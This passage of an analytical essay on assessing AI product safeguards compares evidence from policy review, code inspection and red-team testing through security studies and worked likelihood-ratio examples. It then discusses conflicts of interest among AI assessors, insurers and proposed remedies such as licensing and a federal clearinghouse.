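Sixteen of the 91 flaws concerned how a whole program stored passwords, managed logins or guarded against forged requests. The reviewer found all 16, and the tool found none. An outsider can't see how a site stores its passwords, just as a user of an AI product can't see whether its maker trains on chats. The tool did better at finding places where an attacker could enter database commands through a form.

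Finifter and Wagner also looked into the 20 flaws that the reviewer missed. Eight were in ready-made code that the teams had built on, which the reviewer had not read. For another eight, the reviewer had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program but overlooked this one. The reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to find the last four. An inspector of the airline assistant could fail in the same ways. For example, they might notice that saved answers skip the filter but miss the same mistake in the code that emails transcripts.

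A different reviewer might have produced different numbers. Finifter's dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes a later experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review the code of one web application. The reviewers did poorly overall, and their results varied widely. None found all seven known flaws, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. An airline therefore learns little from an inspector's years of experience, and might do better to test the inspector with planted faults, as it would an AI reviewer.

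### Four techniques on medical records systems

Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, compared four techniques on three medical records systems, two of which Austin and Williams had studied in 2011. They attacked the systems by hand, first with planned tests and then by free exploration. They also used an automated attack tool and a code scanner, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

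| Technique | Flaws in three systems (Austin and colleagues) | Flaws in OpenMRS (Elder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attacks by hand | 136 | 37 |
| Free exploration by hand | 13 | 185 |
| Automated attacks | 732, from two systems | 23 |
| Automated code scanning | 1,516 | 823 |

Both groups found very little overlap between the flaws that different techniques revealed. Austin and colleagues called the sets of flaws "largely orthogonal", and no technique found every type. Planned attacks were best at revealing design flaws, such as a page that opens without a password, while the scanner found the most coding mistakes. In OpenMRS, only one of the 823 flaws the scanner found was also found by another technique.

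However, these totals are a poor basis for ranking the techniques. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted alerts rather than distinct flaws. In OpenMRS, the attack tools raised about 34 correct alerts for every distinct flaw. If they are right and the ratio was similar, the 732 would shrink to about 21. The totals also leave out severity. The researchers rated 165 of the 185 flaws from free exploration as more severe, but only 142 of the scanner's 823. Finding those 185 flaws took the work of 62 students, although exploration still produced the most flaws per hour (2.2, against 1.2 for scanning).

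The testers' plans also shaped the results. In the earlier study, 58 of the 137 planned tests concerned logging, as did 99 of the 136 flaws the tests revealed. For OpenMRS, only five of the 131 planned tests concerned logging, and they revealed three logging flaws. Likewise, an auditor who writes forty questions about bereavement fares will learn a lot about how the product handles that topic, but nothing about how it handles baggage.

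A scanner is also a poor substitute for an inspector who knows what the maker promised. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 scanners, concludes that they mainly detect low-level coding mistakes, and that researchers have shown only a minority of these to be exploitable. It calls for better coverage of insecure design and wrong settings. The assistant's timeout fault is one such design flaw. Code that gives a draft a score of 1.0 is ordinary, and nothing in it would trigger a scanner unless somebody had specified what the score is for.

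### Flaws that every method missed

None of these studies could count the flaws that all the techniques missed. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, avoided this problem by using seven real programs where other researchers had planted 112 known bugs. They ran five code scanners and 13 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until something breaks.

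By an automatic comparison of bug types, the fuzzers alone found 33 of the 112 bugs, the scanners alone found 30, both found 10 and neither found 39. If the two methods had found bugs independently, both would have found about 15. But some of the scanners' more than 44,000 reports matched a bug's type only by luck. Two of the researchers read the relevant reports and judged that only 12 bugs had a report clear enough to lead a programmer to the fault. Counting only those 12 for the scanners, the 18 tools together found at most 55 bugs.

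One bug existed only on 32-bit computers, so fuzzers running on 64-bit machines could not have triggered it however long they ran. Similarly, testers working on a day without disruptions could not trigger the assistant's disruption mode.

The nearest recent comparison is of programs written by an AI model. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write six web applications twice, once with a list of security requirements and once without, and confirmed 75 flaws in the twelve programs. Of these, 28 were found only by code scanning, 24 only by automated attacks, 11 only by manual testing, and 12 by more than one method. The worst flaw, which let an attacker forge any user's login, had to be confirmed by hand, and the most serious automated alert was false. These counts are less solid than they look, since one person judged every flaw and rated 46 of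 the 75 as low in severity.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used document review, code inspection and red-team testing on the same AI products. The security studies are good evidence that code review and testing catch different faults, but they leave out document review, so the airline can't use them to judge how much to trust a policy.

### A worked example for the filter

Auditors can still reason carefully about the strength of evidence if they state their assumptions. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the safeguard works than if it does not. To update their confidence, auditors multiply:

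odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the filter works / probability if it does not)

Suppose "works" means that every draft reaches the filter and that the filter catches at least 90% of unsupported drafts. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Result | Probability if the filter works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy requires the filter | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
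| The code shows the filter on every route | 0.95 | 0.15 | 6.3 |
| The filter passes a test | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |

An auditor who starts undecided gives odds of 1 to 1 that the filter works. The policy raises the odds to 1.36 to 1, a probability of 58%. The code then raises them to 8.6 to 1 (90%), and the passed test raises them to 155 to 1 (99%). The policy adds little because most makers with a broken filter also have a policy.

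An auditor can calculate such figures for the test. Suppose testers give the filter 40 unsupported answers and pass it if it catches at least 34. A filter that catches 90% of such answers will pass 90% of the time, and one that catches 72.5% will pass about 5% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence against the lower rate. But a filter that catches 85% also falls short of the standard, and it will pass 61% of the time. A pass is weak evidence against that possibility, because the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, hardly better than the policy's.

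To measure how strong the evidence from a policy review is, researchers would need data like those in the imagined study of 200 products, where reviewers approved 85 of the 155 products whose safeguard worked and 15 of the 45 whose safeguard didn't. In that study, approval multiplies the odds that a safeguard works by 1.6. The figure of 6.3 for code inspection may be too high, because the reviewer of the contest programs missed 20 of the 39 flaws that the tool found, and if a reviewer misses half of all flaws, a clean review only doubles the odds. The higher figure assumes that tracing every route around one filter is easier than looking for anything that might be wrong, which seems reasonable.

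### When a result is negative

The same probabilities show how much a bad result should lower the auditor's confidence. The second column is for each bad result on its own, starting from even odds. The third assumes the other two results were good.

| Bad result | Chance that the filter works, from this result alone | Chance if the other two results are good |
|---|---|---|
| No policy requires the filter | 14% | 95% |
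| The code does not show the filter on every route | 6% | 59% |
| The filter fails the test | 10% | 47.5% |

Missing code or a failed test therefore counts against the filter more than a missing policy does. But a missing policy still lowers the auditor's confidence by 36 points, while having one raised it by only eight, because the example assumes that nearly every maker with a working filter writes a policy. A start-up with ten employees may not write one, even if its filter works. If only 80% of makers with a working filter had a policy, a missing policy would lower the auditor's confidence to 40% instead of 14%.

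The test and the codebase inspection rank differently in the two columns. Starting from even odds, a bad result from the inspection is more damaging than a failed test. The order reverses when the other evidence is in place, because an auditor who sees a failed test also loses the large boost that a pass would have given.

An auditor who reaches 59% or 47.5% should gather more evidence. The 59% applies only while the inspector may have misread the code. If the inspector runs a copy of the program and sees a draft reach the customer unchecked, the promise to check every answer is false, regardless of the policy and the test result. After a failed test, the obvious next step is to test the filter on 40 new answers. The auditor's confidence returns to 94% if the filter passes and drops to 9% if it fails again.

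### Shared sources and shared blind spots

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if an auditor who already knew whether the filter works could not use one result to better predict another. In practice, this condition often isn't met.

The simplest exception is evidence that shares a source. Suppose the auditor reads the filter policy and a security questionnaire, then interviews the manager who wrote both. Multiplying by 1.36 three times gives 71%. But if the manager copied the questionnaire from the policy and repeats the policy in the interview, the auditor has only one piece of evidence, and the right figure is still 58%.

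A shared blind spot is harder to notice. Suppose the maker gives the inspector and the testers the same copy of the assistant, and in one out of every 25 products with a broken filter, the filter works in that copy but not on the live website. In those cases, the code and test results will look just as they would if the filter worked. The separate probabilities that a broken filter gets a good result can stay at 0.15 for the code and 0.05 for the test, because they already include these cases. But the chance that it gets both good results rises from 0.75% to 3.6%. After all three good results, the auditor's confidence is 97% instead of 99%, so the chance of being wrong is about five times as high, at 3% instead of 0.6%.

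More tests of the same copy would barely help. Even a thousand could not raise the figure above 97.1%, because the copy would pass them all even if the product differed from it. A test on the live website that was as strong as the first test would raise the figure to 99.8%.

The security studies include an example of tools that share blind spots. Hassler and colleagues found that the fuzzers caught mostly the same bugs. The best one found 37 on its own, and the other 12 together added only six more.

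Dependence between methods can also help the auditor. Suppose two methods each find half of all faults and never raise a false alarm, and an auditor starts at even odds that a product has one fault or none. If the methods find the same half, together they miss half of the faults, and two clean results give the auditor 67% confidence that the product has no fault. If they work independently, they miss a quarter, and the confidence rises to 80%. If they find opposite halves, they miss none, and it rises to 100%. The contest programs suggest that code review and attack testing are often closer to finding opposite halves than the same half, although both will miss some faults. So after a clean test, an airline will usually gain more from an hour of code reading than from another hour of similar questions.

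### Why no single ranking holds

In the filter example, a good test result is the strongest evidence and a good policy the weakest, but that order depends on the promise being checked. Suppose the promise is to contain harmful faults within four hours, and that a competent team does so 95% of the time and a poor team half the time. Passing one live drill then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Records of eight past incidents, all contained on time, are much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 170, provided that the list is complete, the times are accurate and the incidents were unrelated.

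Testing gives even weaker evidence that a company is obeying the ban on training. In the earlier example, a model that had trained on the chats repeated a planted phrase only one time in ten, so the phrase's absence favors compliance by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Financial auditors rank re-performance, which means repeating a procedure themselves, above reading documents, but when a company promises not to do something, outsiders have no procedure to repeat.

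The order also depends on which claim the auditor wants to make. The next table compares the three kinds of evidence for each promise and the four claims about it.

| Promise | Claim | Policy and record review | Codebase inspection | Red-team testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | It exists | Weak support, since a policy can describe a filter that nobody built | Can support or refute | Leaves open, since a careful model can look like a filter |
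| | Its design is sound | Can refute, for example if managers approved a setting that only reports problems | Can support or refute the routes; leaves the catch rate open | Can support or refute the catch rate; may miss rare routes |
| | It operated from January to June | Can support or refute, except where the log is wrong | Can refute, from the change history | Leaves open, apart from the days of the test |
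| | It reduces harm enough | Can refute, from complaints and refunds | Leaves open | Can support or refute, if the questions are a random sample |
| No training on chats | It exists | Can support or refute, since the contract is the safeguard | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| | Its design is sound | Can refute, if a supplier's terms allow training | Can support or refute, if it covers the training code | Leaves open |
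| | It operated from January to June | Can refute; some support from a full list of training runs | Can refute; weak support | Can refute, if a model repeats a planted phrase |
| | It reduces harm enough | Leaves open | Leaves open | Can refute, if a model reveals customers' details |
| Containment in four hours | It exists | Can support or refute | Leaves open, apart from the alarm and the off switch | Leaves open |
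| | Its design is sound | Can refute, for example if a supplier has a day to reply | Can refute, for example if there is no emergency switch | Can refute; weak support from one drill |
| | It operated from January to June | Can support or refute, with tickets and complaints together | Leaves open | Leaves open, apart from the night of the drill |
| | It reduces harm enough | Can support or refute, from refunds paid during faults | Leaves open | Leaves open, since a drill reaches no passengers |

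Some kinds of evidence also go out of date faster than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it and of a company's governance. They judge that audits of behaviour give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but also cost the most and go out of date fastest, because attacks and models keep changing. Governance changes slowly, so an audit of it stays useful for longer. These are judgements about frontier developers rather than measurements, but the airline faces the same trade-off. Suppose, as before, that each weekly release has a 1% chance of breaking the filter. If nobody checks or repairs it, 99% confidence in June that the filter works falls to about 76% by December, after 26 releases. The ban on training, however, stays in the contract until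 the two companies agree to change it.

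## Who gathers the evidence, and who pays?

The likelihood ratios in the filter example assume that the auditor sees every result. Suppose the maker instead hires three testing firms, each with its own 40 unsupported answers, and shows the airline only one passing report. A working filter would almost certainly pass at least one of the three tests. A filter that catches only 72.5% of unsupported answers has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The likelihood ratio of the pass therefore falls from 18 to 7. With ten tests and nine hidden reports, it falls to 2.5. The airline would read the same report in each case, and all the testers could be honest.

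### How selection affects each kind of evidence

A maker given a month's notice of an audit can write an excellent incident plan even if its night engineers never read it. Records of past events are harder to invent, because a forged incident ticket has to match the emails in the airline's inbox and the entries in the configuration log.

Choosing records is much easier than forging them. In the earlier example, engineers opened stored chats 2,000 times, and a random sample of 25, all with approval, put the share without approval below 11.3%. If the maker picks the 25 records, it can supply 25 with approval even if nobody approved the other 1,975.

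The usual problem with code is that some of it is missing. Suppose the maker keeps its software in 60 collections and shares 54 of them. If it left out six at random, a collection containing a fault would have a 10% chance of being left out. But companies tend to withhold what they consider sensitive, which for this maker could well include the training code. The inspector can look for gaps by trying to build the assistant from the shared code, since the build will usually fail if a necessary file is missing. But this test won't reveal that the training code is missing, because that is a separate program and the assistant will build without it.

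Testers need enough time and a broad enough scope. Suppose one attack in 1,000 gets a false refund promise out of the assistant, and a team can try 200 attacks a day. The team has a 33% chance of finding at least one such attack in a two-day contract and an 86% chance in a ten-day contract. A maker could also pay only for tests of prompt injection and truthfully report that outside experts found no serious problems.

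Auditors can prevent much of this by drawing their own samples from complete logs and asking for a list of all the code before reading any of it. They should report how long the tests lasted and what the company excluded. They should also ask whether anyone else tested the product that year and request those reports.

### Paying for an opinion

NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, considers self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It adds that staff may examine their own work less rigorously if they expect outsiders to read an internal review.

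An outside assessor can be lenient too if the company is an important client. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and may depend financially on the companies they evaluate. An assessor with four clients that each pay the same amount would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Paying an auditor in advance, as in the pymetrics audit, does not reduce the incentive to please the company in the hope of another contract.

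Having other income helps an assessor more. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An assessor in that position can publish an unwelcome finding without risking its survival, though a developer can still refuse it access next time.

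An auditor's opinion can still be useful when the company being audited pays for it. Listed companies pay their financial auditors, and in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work much as accounting firms do. But financial auditors answer to a public overseer, the PCAOB, and most AI assessors have no equivalent overseer.

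The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, would give its members considerable discretion, saying they may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. A developer knows best when a model is ready for a useful test and when a test would be embarrassing, so an outsider needs some way to learn whether the developer chose the date to get useful results or to avoid embarrassment.

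### The dispute over AIUC

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells related insurance. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain a policy backed by the certificate. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

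In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the standard. He cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. For example, a stricter standard would probably mean fewer certified firms and so fewer insurance customers.

Outside auditors have a more familiar conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses its auditor and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser cites the dispute over quick SOC 2 reports as a warning of where this can lead.

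AIUC itself accredits these auditors, and Schellman was the first. "Accredited" can mislead here because it often suggests approval by an outside authority. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates come from certification bodies that a separate organisation has accredited, and AICPA governs SOC 2. Zeltser finds no such external body behind AIUC-1. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) agrees about the accreditation but says the auditor performs the tests. Zeltser and Schellman's own account of the process both say AIUC performs them.

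Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings because a strict agency risked losing clients to a more lenient one. An AI vendor can likewise look for a more lenient auditor, but AIUC itself faces less of this pressure for now, since Mindgard knows of no other published standard for AI agents with its own certification and adversarial tests.

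AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC, co-founder Rajiv Dattani says insurers do not want lax requirements "because they're the ones paying". They also do not want needlessly burdensome requirements, because then nobody would buy the insurance.

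Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, support the reply with two historical examples. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to research the risks and certify products. In 1959 insurers set up an institute that later rated cars for crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags. The article credits the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, though much of that fall came before the institute existed.

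The reply is weaker if AIUC does not pay the claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer, citing media reports. Partner insurers such as Beazley issue the policies and pay the claims, while AIUC prices the risk and earns a commission, perhaps with a bonus when losses are low. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC places $10 million of premiums a year, keeps 15% and gets another 5% if claims stay low. A run of large claims could cost the partner insurer many millions, while AIUC would lose its $500,000 bonus and keep the other $1.5 million. AIUC would also risk losing the partner, which might matter more than the bonus, but that loss would come later and is less certain.

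Insurance also gives AIUC a financial reason to certify carefully only if the certified company buys a policy, which is optional. Without a policy, AIUC loses no insurance income when the company's product gives a false answer. Some broken promises may never lead to a claim. If the maker of the airline assistant secretly trains on chats, passengers are unlikely to find out, so no insurer pays or has a financial reason to check. AIUC's argument is strongest for failures that customers notice and can put a price on, such as invented refunds. An airline that relies on this argument should ask whether the maker has a policy, what the policy excludes and whose money pays the claims.

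### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes.

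The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct the outside assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might give an outside firm full access and freedom to publish, while the other might give a regular contractor a week and a short list of approved topics.

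The article discloses that Schellman, where Desai is chief executive, sells AI assurance. Stricter rules on who may do such work would probably bring the company business. The objection is still sound, because the word "independent" excludes very few assessors unless somebody defines it.

Desai also writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls under review. AIUC's process raises this concern because its team helps clients fill gaps in their safeguards before testing them. Desai still calls the joint offering from AIUC and AICPA a promising step. As an outside auditor, Schellman provides some of the separation AIUC lacks, but AIUC accredits it.

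### Five remedies

The proposed remedies differ mainly in who chooses the assessor and who suffers if the assessor is too lenient.

| Remedy | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What a lenient assessor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation and disclosure | The developer | The developer | Its accreditation |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Typically the developer | Probably its state approval |
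| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | Its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees | Its accreditation |

**Accreditation and disclosure.** Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of their work. The think tank interface has proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit assessors for competence and independence. Its proposal would require outside assessments by default and exempt a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

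These measures would exclude unqualified firms and reveal some conflicts of interest, but the developer could still choose the most lenient accredited firm. A reader who learns that an assessor earns half its income from one client would still have to guess how much that affected the report.

Several US proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, writes that Connecticut has gone furthest. A law passed there in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A company certified by one of them would have an advantage in court, though not complete protection from liability. A California bill that offered stronger protection failed.

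Such an advantage gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient certificate more damaging, because people harmed by the product may find it harder to win compensation. Weil argues that full protection from liability encourages a developer to do only what earns the certificate, even when it knows of other cheap ways to reduce the risk. Connecticut's partial protection should have a similar but weaker effect.

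In June 2026, two members of Congress set out a more detailed federal version in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Their discussion draft covers companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to audit it twice a year.

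To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report who funds it. The draft leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the director of a federal centre for AI standards. Those rules would be hard to write, because the verifier's main clients would be in the AI industry.

The provisions on access are stronger. A developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and reasonable access to staff and systems, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose narrow security restrictions, but the verifier would have to describe any important limit on scope or access in its report. These requirements would directly address the problems of missing code and narrow tests. The director could also order an extra audit to check the findings of an earlier one.

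A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks acceptably. However, the draft would protect it from almost all lawsuits if such a risk led to a disaster. Victims could sue only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take on the work without some protection, but under the draft a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence and future income, and would not have to pay damages.

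The whole section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Weil, the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July and would still require large developers to retain licensed verifiers.

**Mandatory insurance.** Weil is a law professor who, like AIUC's Trout and Dattani, contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues. Weil thinks licensing cannot solve the problem, because a government that uses private verifiers for lack of expertise would also lack the expertise to notice when one grades too leniently. Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could assess the developer itself or hire specialists, and it would pay for the mistake if it underestimated the risk.

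Insurers would have little past data for setting premiums. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before any launch had failed under a policy, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. A developer that let assessors see more of its systems could then get a lower premium, whereas one that pays for its own certificate may save money by showing less.

The incentive covers only losses the insurer can pay. An insurer with $2 billion loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $2 billion one, so the premium will not reflect the difference. Weil accepts this and proposes further measures for extreme risks, including public oversight and shared liability, under which every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

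**A federal clearinghouse.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers no longer choose their own. An auditor would then gain little by pleasing a developer, because the developer could not hire it again.

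Of the five, this most directly prevents a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Its main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary, and companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure, since partisan influence over federal agencies is growing, according to the same proposal. Assigning auditors at random from those with the right skills would make favouritism harder.

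### Independent but too narrow

An independent assessor can still check the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's hiring law, which required independent auditors but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Assigning auditors at random would not have helped, because any auditor would have calculated the same few figures.

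The Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in different expertise. But it says it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The graders who disagreed about whether an answer was supported had no stake in the result, so a conflict of interest does not explain their disagreement.

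The accord and the draft bill concern frontier developers, so neither would require anyone to assess the airline's assistant. The airline could choose and pay a tester itself. Weil notes that manufacturers now pay Underwriters' Laboratories for its tests, and that this works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones at risk. An airline that has to honour its assistant's false refund promises is also at risk, so it wants a tester who finds them. If a thorough test cost C$60,000, twenty airlines that use the same assistant could split the cost at C$3,000 each, and then test their own settings separately. They would still need the maker's permission to read the assistant's code.

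This works less well for the ban on training. If a model reveals what passengers wrote in their chats, the passengers suffer most of the harm, so an airline might be content with a quick look at the contract. The passengers would have no say in choosing the reviewer.
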